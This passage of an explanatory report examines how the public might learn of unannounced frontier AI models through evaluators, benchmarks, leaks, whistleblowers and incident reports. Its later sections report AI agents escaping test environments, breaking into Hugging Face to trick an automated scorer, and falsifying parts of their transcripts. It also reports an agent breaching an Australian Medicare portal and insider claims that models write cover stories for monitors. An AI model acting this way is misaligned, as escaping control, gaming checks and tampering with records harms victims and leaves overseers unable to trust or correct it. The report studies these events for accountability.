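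Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve team members and choose which staff some assessors spoke to. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's commitment. Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion, at least for the first phase.

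Transluce's announced terms revealed that OpenAI expected to have at least one internal-only model in December, and METR's announced assignment revealed that the company had a reinforcement learning run larger than any before it. Neither revealed how capable the resulting models were.

An evaluator embedded with the 2027 developer would probably know about its model by 1 February. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the evaluator could warn the public about a serious risk that spring, even if the developer removed the model's name and most details from the warning. Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, the evaluator could not publish results about the model until the developer released the model.

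### Benchmarks and anonymous models

Public benchmarks let outsiders compare many models on the same tasks, but only if they can run the models. When a developer publishes its own scores for an unreleased model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, outsiders have to trust that the developer ran the tests fairly.

Unannounced models do sometimes appear on comparison sites. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating. In the usual formula, a model with a rating *D* points higher than its opponent has this chance of winning a vote:

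1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. The votes show developers how ordinary people react to a model, so developers sometimes submit an unreleased model under a code name.

In late April 2024, visitors to LMArena noticed a surprisingly good model called "gpt2-chatbot". Similarly named models followed, and when OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, it confirmed that one of them had been a version of the new model. In April 2025, a model called "Quasar Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released 11 days later. Google's image model "nano-banana" impressed LMArena's visitors in August 2025 and became an official product the same month.

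In each case, attentive users learned of a model days or weeks early and could try it themselves, unlike readers of most leaks. They could not be sure who had made it, even if they asked the model, because models sometimes name the wrong developer. A model tested under a code name also does not always become a product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4.

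This method works only because the developer wants the public's votes. A company that plans to keep a model for its own researchers has no reason to submit it, and the 2027 model might not appear on such a site until August.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Researchers can also measure how much companies disclose. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point when it discloses enough about a topic, such as its training data or how people use its flagship model. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, cites a help page and a system card as evidence of how Anthropic's web crawler collects data.

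Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in that edition that the average score had dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop may come from changes in the index, since the researchers added harder questions and companies they had not scored before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people used their models after release, and what effects that use had. These are among the facts the public would most need to judge how much a powerful model matters.

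A high score on the index means that a company publishes a lot about its flagship model. The company could still have a much stronger model in-house, and the index doesn't test whether the published information is true.

The AI Agent Index covers products that can take many steps on their own. For the 2025 edition, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent, including what it can do, how much freedom it has and what safety testing its developer has published, but gave no overall score. For 25 of the 30 agents they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found none from outside testers.

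They also checked whether the agents normally identify themselves as AI, and found no documented practice of doing so for 21 of them. This is the closest any of these monitors comes to addressing personal contact, but it describes only a product's usual behaviour, so a person who receives an email can't use the index to find out whether an agent wrote it.

The table below shows what the public can learn from each method.

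| Method | Existence | Capability | Use | Contact with a given person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Only that a company has room to train a large model | No | No | No |
| Outside tests before release | Usually at launch or later | Yes, for the tasks tested | Very little | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Sometimes before release, if the terms allow | Conclusions, often without the evidence | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
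| Public benchmarks | No, they need a model that testers can reach | Yes, for the tasks tested | No | No |
| Anonymous models on comparison sites | Sometimes, days or weeks before launch | A rough impression | No | Visitors know they are using AI, but not which model |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Released flagship models only | Whether the company discloses it | Whether the company discloses it | No |
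| AI Agent Index | Released agents only | What developers have documented | Intended uses and degree of freedom | Only whether an agent normally identifies itself |

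## Would insiders or leaks reveal an unannounced model?

Outside evaluators who see an unreleased model have usually agreed to limits on what they publish. Employees owe their company confidentiality too, but there are far more of them, and they write documents that can be exposed by accident. In March 2026 a misconfigured website revealed one unreleased model, and in November more than two dozen people talked to a reporter about other unreleased models.

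### The leak of March 2026

Anthropic runs its blog on an off-the-shelf content management system, software that stores the text and images for its pages. Files that staff uploaded were public unless someone changed a setting. Fortune (2026) explained that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve pages Anthropic had never published.

Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, located the material. Pauwels found nearly 3,000 unpublished files, and the important one was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Many of the others were unused banners and logos. One title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another file described a retreat at an English manor where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

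Fortune told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed them to the public. That evening, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the draft's contents. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, a model in a new tier above Opus. Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher" scores than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that early-access customers were testing the model, called it "a step change", and blamed the exposure on "human error".

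Anthropic announced the model 12 days later. The public therefore probably learned of it about 12 days earlier than planned, though Anthropic could have changed its schedule after the leak. The draft carried a publication date, but Nolan doesn't give it.

The early news depended on someone leaving a setting unchanged, two researchers coming across the files, and a journalist hearing about them before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic then confirmed the model when it could have declined to comment. Most importantly, the draft existed because Anthropic was preparing a launch. A company that plans to keep a model for its own researchers has little reason to write a blog post about it.

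Other accidental leaks have also mostly concerned products. A few days after the Mythos story, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a coding tool it already sold. In the autumn, users went looking for traces of new models in websites and software. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese news article, describes what they found:

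- A usage page for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, listed "gpt-6.2-astra". On one account, this model had handled 19.8 per cent of requests between 26 October and 1 November, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra.
- On 1 November a screenshot showed a hidden "Mythos 5.5" label in the code of Anthropic's website. The label was gone the next day.
- On 13 October LiteLLM, an open-source tool, automatically added "claude-fable-5-5" after detecting the name in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. The entry soon disappeared because nobody could find confirmation from Microsoft.

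The first of these clues was right. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two weeks after users spotted the name. But OpenAI seems to have been testing the model on customers by then, so it was no longer purely internal.

### What sources told Axios

Insiders can reveal models that their companies have not announced. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The table separates the sources' claims from what the companies have said.

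| What the sources alleged | What the companies have said |
|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Both have disclosed unreleased models, but neither confirmed how large the gap is |
| The models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | Both have described earlier escapes from test environments; their quoted replies don't address the newest models |
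| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for monitors | Their quoted replies don't address this |
| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, or stop training new ones | OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow releases; Anthropic has delayed pretraining for a recent model |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Anthropic says it may hold back "even when it costs us"; OpenAI's quoted reply doesn't address this |

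Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". With that remark, the spokesperson was responding to the idea of internal-only models, and neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic has a model too dangerous to release. Exame notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

The two dozen anonymous sources are strong evidence that the debate is real, since so many people would be unlikely to invent the same dispute, but they are weaker evidence about the models. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of those who told her about the debates work outside the two companies. She doesn't say how many had used the models themselves. People who are losing an argument at work may also be more likely to contact a reporter.

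The article included no model names, training dates or test scores. Readers learned that something worrying was probably happening inside both companies, but not which model to ask about.

### Whom can an employee tell?

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, but only if they report to certain people. The text on FindLaw lists the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and colleagues who have the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not the press. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even when danger is imminent.

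The protection also depends on the employee's job. "Covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that causes harm. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. According to LawAI, a court might decide that covered employees include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

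This law does not protect contractors. Amendments removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators either, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour.

Suppose an engineer at the 2027 developer starts using its new model in February and thinks the public should know about it. SB 53 doesn't protect her for revealing it, because an unannounced model is not in itself a catastrophic risk or a violation. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has lied about the model's catastrophic risks, the law protects her if she tells the Attorney General, but not if she tells a news outlet such as Axios.

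The behaviour that Mills's sources described could come closer to a reportable violation. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and any employee can report a failure to do so. But the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and Mills's sources were partly describing internal tests.

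Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. The company's directors normally see the reports and responses every quarter. The channel could help fix a problem, but it keeps the information inside the company. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report, particularly if few people can use the channel.

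The European Union lets more people report. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office launched an online tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders. They can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) said legal protection against retaliation would begin on 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law would probably do little for her if her American employer found out and fired her.

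The European Commission's whistleblower tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, so the dispute over whether the Act covers internal models also affects what insiders can report through it. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figures on use, and California's first yearly summary of employee warnings is not due until 2027, so it is hard to say whether either channel works.

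No federal law fills the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says they could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Including Congress matters because its members can hold public hearings.

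Senator Chuck Grassley's office says twenty-two groups have backed the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

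Securities law may offer some staff a better incentive. Legal 500 notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud, while Grassley's bill offers no reward. An Anthropic employee with evidence that the company had misled investors about an internal model might earn money by reporting it, but the evidence would go to the regulator first.

### What it costs to speak

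An employee who goes public can lose a job and a great deal of money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after media coverage, while the law offered him little help. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risks that were still legal.

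SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making the reports the law protects. A confidentiality agreement can still stop an employee from describing an unreleased model to a journalist, and Grassley's office says such agreements discourage even people who want to talk to the government.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

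SB 53 makes a retaliation case somewhat easier to win. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI reasonably says would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

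Some insiders will accept losing money to leave and speak out, as Jacob Coxon did. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would become his to keep, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry through his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

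Coxon described models that recognise when someone is testing them and a race that could push companies to cut corners, but he didn't announce a hidden model. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. An employee can warn the public about the industry without revealing a specific secret, so such warnings may be much more common than disclosures about particular models.

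### Must a secret this large come out?

It is tempting to assume that too many people know about a frontier model for it to stay secret. Researchers train it, engineers keep the computers running, and other staff may use it every day. Early customers, government testers and evaluators may know about it as well. A simple calculation shows when the assumption is reasonable. If *n* people know the secret for *m* months, and each has a chance *q* of leaking it in any month, then:

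chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nm*)

In the 2027 example, staff use the model for four months before any partner does. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, so the table uses two invented values.

| People who know | *q* = 0.1% a month | *q* = 0.01% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 33% |
| 200 | 55% | 8% |
| 20 | 8% | 1% |

A leak within four months is almost certain with 1,000 people and the higher rate, but unlikely with 20 people at either rate. The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, which isn't quite true. One resignation can encourage others, and a frightening model would probably make everyone who knew about it more willing to talk. The formula also leaves out accidents such as the Mythos leak.

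The record of leaks looks impressive partly because it leaves out the secrets that didn't leak. Some stayed secret until the company itself disclosed them, which seems to be how the public learned of Model 2, the pause in internal access to OpenAI's long-horizon model, and the contractors' key to Mythos Preview.

Future models may be easier to keep secret. Tighter security at OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the number of people who know what a new model can do. If a model writes the training code and runs the experiments for its successor, fewer engineers need to know about the successor. AI workers don't have personal contacts in the press, but they can still disclose information. An early version of Mythos Preview posted details of its own sandbox escape on public websites.

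Kokotajlo compares this future with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He says Moscow knew more about the project than Congress did, and the history largely supports him. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The War Department hid the money in larger budgets and briefed only a handful of congressional leaders, beginning in 1944. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate investigation into war spending, got his first full briefing in April 1945, after becoming president.

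The Soviet government knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the first test. *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, also describes how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

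The Manhattan Project did leak, but to a foreign government that had reason to keep quiet. Thieves or spies could similarly learn about an AI company's best model long before its customers do. The comparison is weaker in other ways. The army ran the project in closed towns during a war, with the press under a voluntary censorship code. AI researchers live in ordinary cities, can change jobs, and can reach millions of people with one post. Their employers also want investors and customers to know how good their technology is. A company could probably hide a model from the public for several months, but hiding it for three years, as the project did, would be much harder.

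### Existence is easier to prove than ability

In March 1944, the Cleveland Press printed a column about a secret city in New Mexico led by Robert Oppenheimer. It repeated rumours that scientists there were working on chemical weapons or explosives. Readers could have learned that the Los Alamos laboratory existed, but not that it was building an atomic bomb.

Leaks are better evidence that an AI model exists than of what it can do. A journalist with a leaked document can ask the company whether the model exists, and the company can confirm it in a short answer. It is harder to check whether the model is "far ahead" of others at hacking, because someone has to run it on a fair set of tests. The Mythos draft contained Anthropic's own sales language, and Anthropic's confirmation repeated some of it. Outsiders had better evidence only after the announcement, when they could check software bugs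 that the company said the model had found.

An employee can offer more than a draft post, such as test results or a description of the model at work. But test results can be selective, and one person may have seen only part of what the model does. If the company removes confidential details from a document before confirming it, readers may lose the numbers they need.

If a model's weights leaked, anyone with enough computing power could run the model and measure its abilities, or misuse them. In the autumn of 2026, people shared a Hugging Face repository that supposedly held a training snapshot of the next Mythos. Kiến Thức reports that it was fake, because the numbers in the files could be regenerated from the file names and so were probably random.

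## Would accidents and attacks reveal an unannounced model?

An accident or an attack could expose a model that nobody has announced or leaked, because confidentiality agreements bind a developer's staff and partners but not a company whose servers the model has broken into. Five incidents during developers' own tests became public in 2026. Blank cells in the table mark unknown dates.

| Incident | When it happened | Victim noticed | Developer knew | A government knew | Public knew | Delay before the public knew |
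|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 13–15 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model posts to GitHub | By 11 May | | Soon afterwards | | 20 July | At least 70 days |
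| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | | | Before 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | | | | September | 93 to 152 days |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim noticed it and published what it knew. News of the others took at least ten weeks to become public.

Anthropic had given its model internet access by mistake, Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. According to Anadolu Agency, an internal model took part, as well as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

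Outsiders saw an unreleased model's post long before they knew what had written it. OpenAI had told its long-horizon model to report test results only on the company's Slack, but the model left its test environment and posted them to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The post described a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI says it closed the post quickly, but other participants in the project had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders were therefore building on an unreleased model's work, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew it.

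Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed this incident at least ten weeks after it happened. If so, the model had escaped its test environment more than a week before OpenAI announced its mathematical result in May, and the announcement didn't mention the escape.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems and moved through them over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had detected the intrusion itself earlier that week. It had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement.

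Hugging Face knew a good deal about what the attacker had done, but not which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published model without restrictions. Both were sensible guesses, since attackers can normally get either kind. But the agents were OpenAI's, and had left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Only a few OpenAI employees used the model that drove most of the attack.

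For five days, the public knew about the attack but not that an unreleased model had taken part. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified. Readers could learn that AI agents were able to break into a well-known technology company, but they would probably have blamed criminals or a foreign government.

OpenAI didn't know who was behind the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name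 of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. According to its technical report on the incident, the activity that triggered the 19 July alert had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that separate misbehaviour, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI. But everyone depended on OpenAI to learn whether the agents were using a model already on sale or one that the public had never heard of, because Hugging Face's records probably couldn't have shown this.

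OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

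Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard about it.

### What the investigations revealed

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could reasonably have thought the second model was about to go on sale. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release.

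The technical report of 26 August gave the fullest description. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The report also revealed that another internal-only model, related to Astra, had been involved in some of the activity on 19 July. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, a month before the public got this description.

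Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

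Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI had written in July that the models did it to get the solutions to their test. The corrected motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks to keep a model under control.

Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

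Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's account of the attack, published four weeks earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have much deeper access after such incidents, including permission to run the models, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Outsiders could then test a developer's explanation, for example by trying to reproduce the behaviour.

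### Ninety-seven days in Australia

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice the intrusion. The agent retrieved non-public information, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The model was unreleased, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

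The delay of 97 days had three parts:

- For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia.
- For the last 14 days, OpenAI's warning had reached a Services Australia inbox but not the public.

Documents released to the Australian parliament in November describe those last two weeks. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September, a government briefing rated the incident "low impact", and the agency's head of information security was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything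 without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office heard about the incident the next day.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. His complaint was fair, since 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. But his government also kept the breach from the public for a while. It had a good reason for secrecy while the portal was online, because an announcement could have helped other attackers, but a weaker one after it took the portal offline.

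OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting the affected organisations, but conceded that it should have told them sooner. The company now plans to notify victims even when it has only partial information, and it monitors models in real time while testing them. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says this allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If OpenAI continues to do this, victims will learn of attacks much sooner, but the public might not, because the victim or the developer still has to publish the news.

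### What must a developer report?

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but none of these rules guarantees that the public will see a report.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
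| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services | No requirement to publish individual reports |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No requirement to publish reports |

An incident report in California must say whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so state officials could learn that a developer has a model the public doesn't know about. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Hugging Face could have done so, though on 16 July it couldn't have told the Office which developer to ask.

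California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it happened. Suppose the 2027 model breaks into another company on 1 March, and its developer takes 54 days to find out, as OpenAI may have taken with Medicare. The developer would discover the incident on 24 April and have until 9 May to tell California. The public would probably have to wait for the 2028 summary, which wouldn't name the company or the model. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

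The EU's rules have a similar weakness, because a developer has nothing to report until it knows its model was involved. Kwon and Casper write that the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. It could therefore cover incidents before release, if the AI Act covers internal models.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about incidents "bilaterally" before making them public in July, according to a Commission official quoted by Financial Express, which cites Reuters. They did this voluntarily. The Commission can't have known about OpenAI's incident long before the public did, since OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July.

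### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Shortly after OpenAI admitted its role, Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, wrote that the attack "(seemingly)" would not be a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois. Transformer took up his point and added that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
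2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but no one has reported any deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds. Nothing published about the attack suggests harm on the scale the law counts as catastrophic, so it doesn't fit the second kind either.

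Arnold's claim is less certain for the fourth kind, which doesn't require injury. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and Wijk and colleagues found that they had tampered with records of their own actions. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, so the exception might not apply. Hundreds of agents working together to attack another company could also be evidence of increased catastrophic risk, since SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes of catastrophe.

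OpenAI could reasonably respond that cheating an automated scorer isn't the same as subverting the company's monitoring. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning showed that they were trying to trick a scorer, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could also say that breaking into a company that hosts AI models and datasets is much less serious than killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

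A cautious developer would probably report such an attack, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting it could reasonably argue that it didn't have to. The developer is the first to decide whether the incident qualifies, and if it decides that it doesn't, the state may never learn about the incident.

New York's law largely follows California's wording, so its shorter deadline wouldn't solve this problem. The European Code looks like a better fit because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if no one is hurt.

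For this attack, though, a duty to report would have made little difference to the public. If OpenAI had owed California a report, it would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company's announcement. A reporting duty would have been more useful in the Medicare case, where a 15-day deadline from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the Medicare breach was far too minor to count under SB 53, and the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

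### What accidents miss

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it searched its records after the Hugging Face attack. The attack also prompted Anthropic to review hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites, and Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found none. Hugging Face's detection of the attack therefore led both developers to look for incidents that other victims could have missed. Without it, the public might have learned of the Medicare breach much later, or never.

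Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible misbehaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No outsider could do this search without the developer's records, and a developer with less money or less interest in finding out might not do it.

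The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and the investigators could still reconstruct the attack. But a more capable model might hide its actions better, and then even an honest developer could give the public a false account.

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, far more than have been publicly named. Some of these incidents may have been trivial. But an incident can stay private even when both the victim and the developer know about it. The victim may keep quiet out of embarrassment, for example, or because it hasn't fixed a weakness, and the developer may prefer silence too.

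When an incident becomes public, it can be better evidence of a model's abilities than a company's own test scores. The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's agents could break into a real company's systems, and the victim had its own records to confirm it. The Medicare breach, which Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated", showed much less. In both cases, the public learned what the agents had done in one place, but not what else the model could do.

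These accidents may become less common. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was testing its models without the safeguards it uses for customers. It has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. Fewer organisations should be harmed, but the public would also hear about fewer unreleased models this way.

Even frequent accidents would reveal only models that cause trouble outside the company. If the 2027 model spends February to June writing good training code for its successor, there is no incident for anyone to report. Transformer describes a worse case, in which a model secretly sabotages its developer's research by changing numbers or hiding inconvenient results. The researchers who rely on that work might not notice for months, and outsiders would be even less likely to find out.

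## Would people know that an AI system is dealing with them?

The programmers who read the long-horizon model's GitHub post in May 2026 were dealing with an unreleased AI, and apparently nobody had told them. They might have wanted to know whether an AI wrote the post and, if so, which model. An AI can also affect people who never communicate with it. If a bank uses one to assess loan applications, for instance, the applicants may want to know whether it influenced the decision. Laws in Europe, California and China now often entitle people to know that they are talking to an AI, but seldom which model it is. Several of the rules on decisions made with AI have yet to take effect.

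### What Europe requires

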